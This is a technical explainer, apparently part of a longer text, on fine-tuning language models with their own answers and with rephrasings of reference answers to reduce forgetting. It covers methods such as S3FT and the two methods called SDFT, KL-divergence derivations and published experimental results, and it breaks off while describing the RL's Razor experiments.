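# Fine-tuning a language model on its own answers and on its own rephrasings of reference answers

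## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and forgetting

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at one kind of task, such as writing Python or answering questions from a company's manual. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a question with a reference answer, also called the gold answer, written by a person or another model. Training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. The model usually scores higher on the task afterwards, but it often scores lower on other things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. One remedy is to replace each gold answer with a correct answer in the model's own wording, wherever the model can produce one.

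The base model is the model before the fine-tuning being studied. Elsewhere the term often means a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from the web. In work on self-written answers, the term nearly always means a model that has also been trained to follow instructions, because only such a model can usefully answer the training questions or reword a reference answer on request.

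### What the training minimises

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use in *Speech and Language Processing*, a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at probability 0.44, "the" at 0.33 and "your" at 0.15. Multiplying such probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$:

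$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every possible answer, good or bad, therefore has some probability, and together these probabilities form the model's distribution for that question. To produce an answer, software picks one token at a time, either at random in proportion to the tokens' probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding).

The products are tiny numbers, so researchers work with their logarithms. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the more probable the answer. Standard SFT, meaning SFT with the gold answers as targets, minimises the negative of this quantity over the training set:

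$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its gold answer and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At each position, the training procedure gives the model the gold answer up to that point, regardless of what the model would have written, and changes the weights to make the next gold token more probable. The loss depends only on the probability of each gold token, so a token that is improbable because it names a variable in an unfamiliar way adds as much to the loss as one that is equally improbable because it corrects a mistake.

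Many of the experiments on self-written answers use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The method freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, this means training up to 10,000 times fewer parameters. The model can still forget, because the added matrices also change its outputs on other tasks.

### One function, two log-probabilities

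A gold answer can be much less probable under a model than the model's own answer, even when both are correct. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. The task is to add two lists with Python's `map` and `lambda`. The gold function calls its inputs `nums1` and `nums2`, stores the output of `map` in a variable, and returns it as a list. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with seven billion weights, wrote an equivalent function that calls the inputs `list1` and `list2` and does everything in one line. Under the Mistral model, the gold function has a log-probability of −84.32 and the model's own function −36.64. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the model's own version is about $5 \times 10^{20}$ times as probable.

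That ratio partly reflects length. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer texts tend to have lower totals, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and the gold function is the longer of the two. The usual correction is to divide the total log probability by the number of tokens. If, for illustration, the gold function takes 45 tokens and the model's own answer 35, the averages are −1.87 and −1.05 per token, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 15% and 35%. That gap is still wide, but far smaller than the original ratio. At the own answer's average rate, the gold function's ten extra tokens would explain about 10 of the 48 units between the log-probability totals.

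Totals are still the right measure of how probable a complete answer is, but per-token figures better measure how unfamiliar its wording is to the model. Even per-token figures are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

A longer answer can have a higher log-probability than a shorter one, so log-probability does not depend on length alone. Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Self-Rehearsal*, give an example in which a user asks whether registering a car requires insurance, and the model has a document with the rule for New York State. The gold answer is 12 words long and has a log-probability of −109.9. The model's answer is twice as long but has a log-probability of −2.4. It copies most of its phrases from the document, and the model tends to give copied tokens a probability close to 1.

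Another reason for caution about such pairs is that the 2025 paper generated its model answers with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The model will almost always assign such an answer a higher probability than a text from elsewhere. The examples do show that a correct answer with a much higher probability was available, and that standard SFT would have trained the model on the less probable reference answer.

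### Forgetting and distribution shift

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the base model had outside the new task, and retention is their preservation. Researchers usually measure both as the change in scores on general benchmarks. The losses can be large. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), scores for general capabilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points after standard SFT. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, acknowledged that a query was not about food for 99.6% of non-food queries before fine-tuning on nutrition questions, but for only 10.7% afterwards. Losses of a few points are also common, and their size depends heavily on the training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that standard SFT causes far less forgetting than its reputation suggests when the settings are chosen with retention in mind.

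An average can also hide forgetting. If a model forgets the answers to a hundred questions and learns the answers to a hundred others, its score stays the same. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compares answers question by question and counts those that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. Most studies of self-written targets report only the net change.

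Distribution shift is something else: the change in the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, from before fine-tuning to after. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over answers it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from $P$, of the log of how many times more probable each answer is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Real questions have too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate the average from a sample.

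The KL divergence between two models depends on which one is used as $P$. For example, suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, that differ only in wording. The base model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and after fine-tuning on B, the model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.37 nats with the base model as $P$ and 0.51 nats with the fine-tuned model as $P$. The second value is higher because half of the fine-tuned model's answers now use a wording that the base model seldom produced. Accuracy on this question was 100% both before and after fine-tuning, so the shift is entirely a change of style.

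The directions are easy to mix up, even between two papers with the same first author. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses the base model as $P$, while *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses it as $Q$. In the later paper, standard SFT on a tool-use dataset moved a seven-billion-weight Qwen model 1.26 nats from its base. Putting the gold answer in the base model's prompt, without any training, moved it 0.68 nats. These numbers give a sense of scale, but they should not be compared directly with divergences from the earlier paper.

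Both papers measure the shift on questions from the new task, whereas forgetting occurs on other tasks, so the link between the two is an empirical finding and not true by definition. In *RL's Razor* the link is strong. A curve fitted to the divergence accounts for 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models, and 96% in a toy image task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation, and includes cases where a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting. It is therefore reasonable to aim for a small shift, but this does not guarantee retention.

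### Changing the targets

The remedy assumes that most questions have many valid answers besides the gold answer. The training target can therefore be the valid answer closest to what the base model would write anyway. If the base model answers a question correctly, its answer becomes the target. Otherwise, the model receives the question again with the gold answer and rephrases that answer. The rephrasing becomes the target if it passes a check for equivalence with the gold answer. If it fails the check, the gold answer is the target. The loss is the same as in standard SFT, and only the targets $y_i$ change.

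The premise holds better for some tasks than for others. Translations, summaries and explanations can be worded in many ways. A school mathematics problem has one correct number but many correct ways of working towards it. If the gold answer is a bare name or date, there is little to reword. Sometimes the developer wants the model to learn the style of the gold answers, such as a fixed house format for customer replies. An answer with the right content in the model's usual style then doesn't serve the purpose of the training.

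### Where the idea comes from

Training a network on its own outputs to preserve what it has learned predates modern language models. In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal for small neural networks. Before the new training starts, the researcher feeds the network random inputs and records its outputs, then mixes these pairs with the new examples. The method doesn't require the original training data.

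In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used the new task's own data instead of random inputs. Before teaching an image classifier new categories, they recorded its old-category outputs on the new images. They then trained it to predict the correct new labels while keeping its old-category outputs close to the recorded ones. This worked even though the new images could be a poor sample of the old task's data. The classifier had separate outputs for old and new categories, so the recorded outputs never conflicted with the correct labels. A language model uses the same output for everything, so its existing answer can conflict with the reference answer. The method therefore came to include a test of correctness to determine, for each question, whether the existing answer is good enough to keep.

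*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already used such a test for a different purpose, which was to teach a model to reason step by step from datasets that mostly contained only final answers. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the attempts that ended in the correct answer. When the model failed, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and had the model write reasoning that led to it, a step they called rationalization. They removed the hint before training, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided. *STaR* therefore used both the model's own answers and answers written with the solution in view, but it aimed to improve accuracy and did not address retention. Its hint also gave the model less information than in later work, which shows the model the complete gold answer, including the working.

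The two lines of research came together in 2024. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, attributed forgetting to the gap between the dataset's answers and the model's distribution. They had the model rephrase every gold answer, including those to questions it could have answered on its own. *Selective Self-Rehearsal*, from IBM Research, instead trained the model on its own answers where a judge accepted them and on gold answers elsewhere, with no rephrasing. (Its abbreviation, SSR, also stands for Self-Synthesized Rehearsal, an unrelated method from the same year.) In 2025 the IBM group combined the two approaches in Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning (S3FT), which uses all three kinds of target in the order described above.

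### Two methods called SDFT

Yang and colleagues named their method Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). Two years later, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues gave the same name to a different procedure. The two are easy to confuse because both use a model that has the gold answer in its prompt.

In the 2024 method, rewrite-SDFT, the model rephrases each reference answer once, before training begins, and ordinary SFT then uses that fixed text. In the 2026 method, on-policy SDFT, the model in training answers the question without seeing the reference answer. A copy of the model with the reference answer in its prompt then computes the probabilities of each possible next token at every position in that attempt. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The attempts come from the model as it changes, so the training text changes too, which is what "on-policy" means.

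A result for one method is not evidence about the other, and the abbreviation SDFT can refer to either. Gupta and colleagues use it for the rewriting method they compare with S3FT, while *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* uses it for the on-policy method. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the methods with a better-informed copy as teacher go by several names, and calls them all self-distillation. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds another variant under a very similar title. Its teacher still has the gold answer in its prompt but supplies probabilities along the text of that answer, so the model in training generates nothing.

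## The procedure from dataset to training set

S3FT builds its whole training set before training begins. For each question, Gupta and colleagues use the base model's own answer if a judge accepts it. Otherwise they use the model's rephrasing of the gold answer, or the gold answer itself if the judge rejects the rephrasing too. The judge can be a simple rule, a set of software tests or another language model. The model is given the gold answer when it writes a rephrasing, but it is trained to produce that rephrasing from the question alone, because users will not supply a gold answer.

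The order of preference follows how probable each kind of text tends to be under the base model. Researchers often express this as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is roughly one divided by the typical token probability. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, measured perplexity on MBPP with Llama 3 8B Instruct. It averaged 4.83 for reference answers, 1.69 for rephrasings and 1.16 for the model's own answers, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 21%, 59% and 86%.

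### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions, and the judge accepts answers and rephrasings in the proportions that Gupta and colleagues report for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The base model writes 1,000 answers, and the judge accepts 495. The model then rephrases the gold answers to the other 505 questions, and the judge accepts 421 of the rephrasings. The remaining 84 questions keep their gold answers. Building the training set takes 1,505 generations and 1,505 judgements, none of which standard SFT needs.

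If the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the model's own answers, the procedure takes $2 - a$ generations per question, so it needs the fewest where the base model is already good at the task. The added computing time is modest when the model writes one answer per question. For the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K, generating the model's own answers took an hour on one A100 GPU, and no training run took more than an hour and a half. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, ran the same sequence of steps on 50,000 mathematics problems with a three-billion-weight Llama model. Writing the targets took 2.4 GPU-hours and training took 5.7.

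Each of the simpler methods skips part of this sequence. Selective Self-Rehearsal has no rephrasing step, so the same 1,000 questions would require 1,000 generations and 1,000 judgements, and would yield 495 of the model's own answers and 505 gold answers. In the 2024 experiments, Gupta and colleagues used the much larger Mixtral-8x7B as the judge, and generation and judging together took up to 48 hours, compared with 12 for training.

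Rewrite-SDFT starts at the rephrasing step for every question, including the 495 that the model could have answered alone. It also needs 1,000 generations, plus 1,000 judgements if the developer checks each rephrasing.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, arrived at the same order of own answer, rephrasing and gold answer, but let the model try ten times at each of the first two stages. They also tested these two stages separately and together on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a modified training loss. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was highest with both stages, at 42.0%, compared with 38.8% with own answers where available, 38.4% with rephrasings for the harder questions only, and 36.6% with gold answers only.

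### How the shares differ between datasets

The mix of targets varies widely. The last column of the table gives the acceptance rate for rephrasings among questions that reached that step.

| Dataset and base model | Own answers | Rephrasings | Gold answers | Acceptance rate of rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 49.5% | 42.1% | 8.4% | 83% |
| MBPP, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 30.2% | 32.4% | 37.4% | 46% |
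| NQ, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 66.0% | 25.6% | 8.1% | 76% |
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.9% | 24.2% | 15.9% | 60% |
| NuminaMath, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.1% | 34.0% | 9.8% | 78% |

The first three rows come from Gupta and colleagues and the last two from Zhao and colleagues, whose models had ten attempts per stage.

On GSM8K, Mistral solves about half of the problems alone, and it produces an accepted rephrasing for most of the others when shown the gold solution. The judge checks only whether the last number in the answer matches the last number in the gold solution. The rephrasing prompt contains that number, so a high acceptance rate is easy to reach and is weak evidence that the reasoning is correct.

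The check on MBPP is much stricter, because the judge runs the code against three test cases and one wrong token can make a program fail. Even with a correct program in the prompt, Mistral wrote a passing version less than half of the time. Of the 372 training examples, roughly 112 ended up with Mistral's own answers, 121 with rephrasings and 139 with gold answers. S3FT therefore changes the training data less on MBPP than on the other two datasets.

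NQ is a variant of Natural Questions in which the model reads a paragraph and either answers a question from it or recognises that the answer is not there. Mistral judged its own answers and accepted two thirds of them, so most of the fine-tuning data consists of answers the model already gives. Its judgments were right in 86% of the 200 cases that Gupta and colleagues checked, so some of the accepted answers are probably wrong.

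The NuminaMath rows use almost the same problems but different models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has had no instruction tuning, solves more problems than Llama without help but makes worse use of a gold solution in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its weaker ability to follow instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that the shares from a published experiment will hold for another model.

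### Sampling the own answers

An answer that is probable under one prompt may be improbable under another, so the model's own answers should be collected with the prompt it will receive in training and in use, including any standing instructions in the finished product. Gupta and colleagues used the same prompt for generation and training on MBPP, but their generation prompt for GSM8K ended with an encouragement to think step by step, which the training prompt lacked. The GSM8K targets therefore came from a slightly different distribution than the one being trained. The effect may have been small, since Mistral probably reasons in steps on such problems anyway, but the experiments don't isolate it. The mismatch is larger for rephrasings, because the prompt that generates them contains a whole solution.

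The next choice is between greedy decoding and random sampling. Gupta and colleagues used greedy decoding with one answer per question, which takes little compute and is repeatable. But a question then counts as unsolved whenever that answer is wrong, even if the model would have solved it on most other attempts. Greedy answers also lack the variety of the model's usual output, so training on them may make its answers more uniform.

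With random sampling, the developer also sets a temperature. At 1, the model's probabilities apply unchanged, and lower values favour the more probable tokens. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and kept those that agreed with the gold answer. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts is

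$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For $p = 0.2$, this rises from 20% with one attempt to 89% with ten. For $p = 0.05$, it reaches 40% with ten attempts and 81% with 32.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate as the model makes more attempts at a question. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect answers, and the model can't solve a particular question. The chance that at least one wrong answer enters the training set is 2% with one attempt, 18% with ten, and 48% with 32. The judge may therefore need to be stricter when the model makes many attempts. This matters most where a model can reach the right final answer by luck, as with multiple-choice questions or questions whose answers are small whole numbers.

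Making many attempts per question also takes far more computing time. For Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, Wu and colleagues spent 12 GPU-hours generating the model's own answers and half an hour on a single pass of rephrasing. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, generating the model's own answers took at least two days and rephrasing took 39 minutes. Starting with one attempt per question and sampling again only where it fails takes less time.

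If several samples are correct, the developer must decide which to keep. Zhao and colleagues picked one at random, so their training set had one answer per question, like the original dataset. Keeping all of them would give more weight to questions the model answers correctly more often, since a question with nine correct samples would have nine times as many targets as a question with one. Another option is to keep the correct answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

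### Selecting answers by their likelihood

Most tests of that last option chose among answers written by other models. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, gathered answers to coding, mathematics and logic questions from six larger models and discarded the incorrect ones. They then trained each smaller model on the remaining answers to which it gave the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 on coding and mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 38.8 when all the answers came from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest of the six.

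On a broader dataset, where the candidates came from existing collections, the same model averaged 35.9 when trained on the most probable answers, 32.8 on random ones and 30.8 on the least probable. Selection also helped when Zhang and colleagues drew all the candidates from one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They sampled ten answers per question and trained a Mistral model on those to which it assigned the highest probability.

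The same paper reports a case in which self-written data lowered performance. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, had it answer the training questions, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 29.4, compared with 36.8 after training on the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions. Two differences from S3FT probably matter. The fresh copies had only been through pretraining, and all of their targets came from a fine-tuned model, whereas S3FT uses rephrasings and gold answers to bring in outside information wherever the model's own answer fails.

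Likelihood can also mislead because some text is predictable without being typical of the model. A repetitive answer has a low perplexity, since each repetition is easy to predict from the one before, but the model may hardly ever choose to write that way. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found this with Mistral-7B on two sets of commonsense questions. Deliberately redundant answers had lower perplexity than direct answers from GPT-4o, although the model was unlikely to produce the redundant style itself. They argue that a better measure of how familiar an answer $\hat{y}$ is to a model $M$ would be its expected similarity $s$ to the answers the model gives:

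$$F(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_M}\left[s(y, \hat{y})\right]$$

If only identical answers count as similar, this equals the ordinary probability of $\hat{y}$. With a looser measure of similarity, the value also rises when $\hat{y}$ resembles other answers the model would give.

To approximate this, Ren and colleagues compute a self-aligned perplexity. The model first answers each question in a small sample. The researchers then put its answer to one question in the prompt as an example of style and compute the perplexity of a candidate answer to another question. This makes candidates that depart from the model's usual style less probable. They used the score to choose between ways of generating a whole dataset, such as different teacher models and prompts, and 50 questions were enough. For Mistral on GSM8K, choosing by ordinary perplexity led to direct answers from Claude and 59.2% accuracy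 after training, while choosing by self-aligned perplexity led to step-by-step answers and 62.7%. The benefit over all tasks was small. Choosing by self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average strategy and 63.5% for the best single strategy.

For long reasoning, the most probable solutions are often not the best training data. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five models on solutions from each of eleven teachers. They measured surprisal, the negative log-probability per token, which is lower for more probable text. For Qwen2.5-7B, solutions from Magistral-Small had a surprisal of 0.55 and gave an accuracy of 47.6%. Solutions from Qwen3-8B had a higher surprisal, 0.65, but gave 52.0%. Solutions from GPT-OSS-20B, the least probable of the three at 1.36, gave 42.7%.

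Their alternative score divides the average rank of a solution's tokens by its average surprisal, where rank 1 is the model's most probable token. A low score means the tokens are improbable but still rank near the top of the model's predictions. Across the five models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy after training averaged 0.86.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, select solutions by how fast the model can learn them. Their measure is the squared length of the loss gradient divided by the loss,

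$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \rVert^2}{\mathcal{L}}$$

Under idealised training in very small steps, the loss falls at the rate $\rho \mathcal{L}$, so a larger $\rho$ means faster learning. Computing gradients for every candidate would be slow, so the method estimates $\rho$ from the model's token probabilities. The solutions it selected outperformed those chosen by other methods on several models and reasoning tasks.

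These results concern how much a model learns, and the best text for learning may not be the best for retention. The score of Yang, Lai and colleagues favours text that differs from what the model usually writes, and a high $\rho$ means a large gradient for a given loss. S3FT uses the model's own answers for questions it can already answer, where there is less to learn and staying close to the base model matters more. These candidates already resemble the model's usual output, so ranking them by likelihood should make less difference than ranking answers from six other models. Picking a correct sample at random is a reasonable default. Ranking by total log-probability favours short answers, and ranking by the per-token average can favour repetitive ones.

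### The leftover questions

For some questions, neither the model's own answers nor its rephrasings of the gold answer pass. These questions are the hardest for the base model, so their gold answers probably contain the most new information. Those gold answers also tend to be the least probable under the model. In *Mind the Gap*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave gold answers an average log-probability of −184 on questions it could solve alone, −281 on questions it could solve only with the gold answer in view, and −296 on the remaining questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three values were −193, −342 and −388. Part of the difference may be due to length, because harder problems usually need longer solutions.

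S3FT keeps the gold answers for these questions. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compared keeping gold answers with dropping the questions. They trained a separate model with reinforcement learning to rephrase gold solutions to 50,000 mathematics problems, and 37,483 of its rephrasings passed the check. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct either on these rephrasings alone or on them together with the gold solutions to the other 12,517 problems.

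| Training data | Examples | Mathematics average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 18.90 | 45.21 |
| Gold answers only | 50,000 | 21.81 | 37.26 |
| Rephrasings, with gold answers for failures | 50,000 | 21.12 | 43.17 |
| Successful rephrasings only | 37,483 | 20.30 | 43.70 |

Dropping the failures reduced the model's gain in mathematics from 2.22 points to 1.40, but general ability was 0.53 points higher. Individual benchmarks had standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.5 points in repeated runs of the main method, so some of the difference in general ability could be noise.

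A quarter of the training set consisted of gold answers, but including them lowered general ability by only about half a point, while using gold answers throughout lowered it by almost eight. In this experiment, the leftover gold answers did much less damage than their share of the data would suggest, and keeping them was the better choice for anyone who wanted the gain in mathematics. The comparison is confounded because the smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps, which alone could reduce both learning and forgetting.

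The harm from dropping questions also depends on how many are dropped. With the GSM8K shares, it would remove 84 questions in 1,000, but on MBPP it would remove 374, including most of the questions that need programs the model can't yet write.

Sampling again is worth trying before either option. Nine more rephrasings for each of the 84 leftover questions would add 756 generations, about half as many as the first pass. The judge needs to be strict here, because passing answers to these questions are the most likely to be lucky guesses.

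A developer can also keep the gold answer but reduce the influence of its least probable tokens. Wu and colleagues excluded from the loss every gold token that the base model gave a probability below 40%, which was 20% to 24% of all tokens. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on MBPP this way, its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 0.2% relative to the base model, instead of 34.7%, and its MBPP score rose by 3.2%. Zhao and colleagues use a gradual version, which multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for it. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) instead lowers the learning rate for whole batches with a high loss.

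Wu and colleagues masked tokens in gold answers to all questions, including those that the model could already answer. For those questions, an improbable token is often just unfamiliar wording. For the leftover questions, improbable tokens are more likely to include the step that the model got wrong, so masking them could remove what it most needs to learn.

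## Why targets in the model's own words should change it less

Training a model on an answer it would probably have written anyway should change it less than training it on an answer written by someone else. Three short derivations make this precise for a single question. They assume sampling at temperature 1. Here $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$, and $a$ is the probability that the judge accepts a sampled answer.

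### Unfiltered samples cancel out

At each training step, software computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of the target fastest, and moves the weights a little that way. If the targets are the model's own samples, the average gradient is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

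The first equality holds because the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, and the division cancels the $p$ in front. The last two hold because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

Suppose a model writes answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and training can adjust only one number, a score that favours A over B. Ignoring the learning rate, each A in the training data raises the score by 0.1 and each B lowers it by 0.9. A hundred samples from the model contain about 90 As and 10 Bs, so the changes add up to 9 − 9 = 0. But if the training data are gold answers whose author always writes B, every example lowers the score by 0.9 at first, and no As offset it.

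At the first step, then, the model learns nothing on average from its own unfiltered answers. Anything it does learn has to come from the judge's choice of which answers to keep.

The balance is exact only on average. A finite training set contains more of some answers than their probabilities imply, and the model drifts towards those. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this kind of noise by subtracting the mean gradient over all samples from the mean gradient over the correct ones. Because the subtracted mean is zero on average, the expected update stays the same, but the actual update usually varies less.

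The cancellation also depends on the temperature. Greedy decoding, which Gupta and colleagues used for S3FT, would return A every time in the example, and each copy would raise the score by 0.1. Training on greedy answers therefore makes the most probable wording even more probable, although in small steps.

### The smallest change that makes every answer correct

Now let the judge discard the answers it rejects. The remaining samples follow a new distribution $q$, with $q(y) = p(y)/a$ for accepted answers and zero for the rest. Every accepted answer is $1/a$ times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is

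$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \log \frac{1}{a} = -\log a$$

Let $r$ be any other distribution that contains only accepted answers. Substituting $p(y) = a\,q(y)$ gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, q) - \log a$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so no such $r$ is closer to the base model than $q$. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues prove the same result as a lemma about rejection sampling, which means drawing samples and discarding the failures.

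The minimum is 0.11 nats for a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, 0.69 nats at 50% and 3.0 nats at 5%. The model therefore has to change very little on questions it nearly always gets right, but a lot on questions it rarely solves, whatever the targets are.

For example, suppose the base model gives probability 0.4 to correct answer A, 0.1 to correct answer B and 0.5 to a wrong answer. The filtered distribution $q$ gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, and is 0.69 nats from the base. A model that always writes A is 0.92 nats from the base, and one that always writes B is 2.30 nats from it. All three are always correct. If B is the gold answer, training the model to always write it moves the model 1.61 nats farther than the minimum, with no gain in accuracy.

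### What the first update improves

The average gradient over accepted samples follows from the same steps:

$$\sum_{y \text{ accepted}} \frac{p_\theta(y)}{a}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{a} \sum_{y \text{ accepted}} \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, a}{a} = \nabla_\theta \log a$$

The first update therefore raises the logarithm of the chance of an accepted answer. This links the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers, a rule or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $a$, and its gradient $\nabla a$ points in the same direction as $\nabla \log a$ for any one question.

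They differ in how much weight each question gets. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that the factor $1/a$ puts more emphasis on hard questions. The factor is 2 for a question the model solves half the time and 20 for one it solves 5% of the time.

A practical training set lies between these two cases, because a question contributes an own answer only if at least one attempt succeeds. With $N$ attempts, and counting a question with no success as zero, the expected update is

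$$\frac{1 - (1-a)^N}{a}\, \nabla_\theta\, a$$

With one attempt, this is exactly the reinforcement learning gradient. For a question with $a = 0.05$, the weight rises from 1 with one attempt to 8 with 10 attempts and 16 with 32. Extra attempts keep some questions out of the next stage and also shift the emphasis among the model's own answers towards questions it finds hard.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of this method, called 1–0 Reinforce, on chemistry questions. At every step the model samples answers and, as in SFT, trains only on correct ones. They compared it with standard SFT and with two methods that also make wrong answers less probable: GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, and SimPO, which takes its correct and incorrect answers from outside the model. 1–0 Reinforce retained prior abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like standard SFT. The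 source of the answers therefore mattered more than training against wrong ones, which did not explain why the model kept its abilities.

They also prove that repeated rounds of sampling, filtering and fitting lead to the closest always-correct model that the network can represent. The proof assumes a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack. It also assumes fresh samples in every round, whereas S3FT draws its samples once.

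### Where real training departs from the derivations

S3FT usually has one target per question and may make several passes, called epochs, over the training set. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the implied goal as a one-hot target, which gives probability 1 to the next token of the training text and 0 to every other token. This target pulls the model towards a single text rather than towards $q$, which spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

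If training reached that goal for some question, the trained model would be $-\log p(y)$ nats from the base model on that question. For the MBPP function that adds two lists, the log-probabilities given earlier put this distance at 84.3 nats for the gold answer and 36.6 for the model's own answer. If the base model solves the exercise on half of its attempts, $q$ is 0.69 nats away. By this measure the model's own answer is a much better target than the gold answer, but both are far from the optimum.

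Ordinary fine-tuning rarely memorises every target so completely. When thousands of questions have one sample each, the peculiarities of individual samples partly cancel, and what the samples have in common should resemble $q$. More epochs and higher learning rates weaken this averaging.

*Retaining by Doing* trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for two epochs on up to five of its own correct answers per question. On an instruction-following task, the model's divergence from its base was 52.4 nats, compared with 61.1 after training on answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model and 2.6 after reinforcement learning. Using self-written targets therefore does not guarantee a small shift. These divergences have the base model as $P$, so they are not comparable with $-\log a$.

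The derivations also don't cover rephrasings, because the model writes them with the gold answer in view. A rephrasing may be very improbable given the question alone, and its divergence need not be related to $-\log a$. The argument for rephrasings relies instead on measurements of how probable they are.

### Does a smaller shift mean less forgetting?

So far the argument concerns only the new task. *RL's Razor* provides the main evidence that a smaller shift on the new task goes with less forgetting of other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so that for a picture of a 4, any even digit was correct. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

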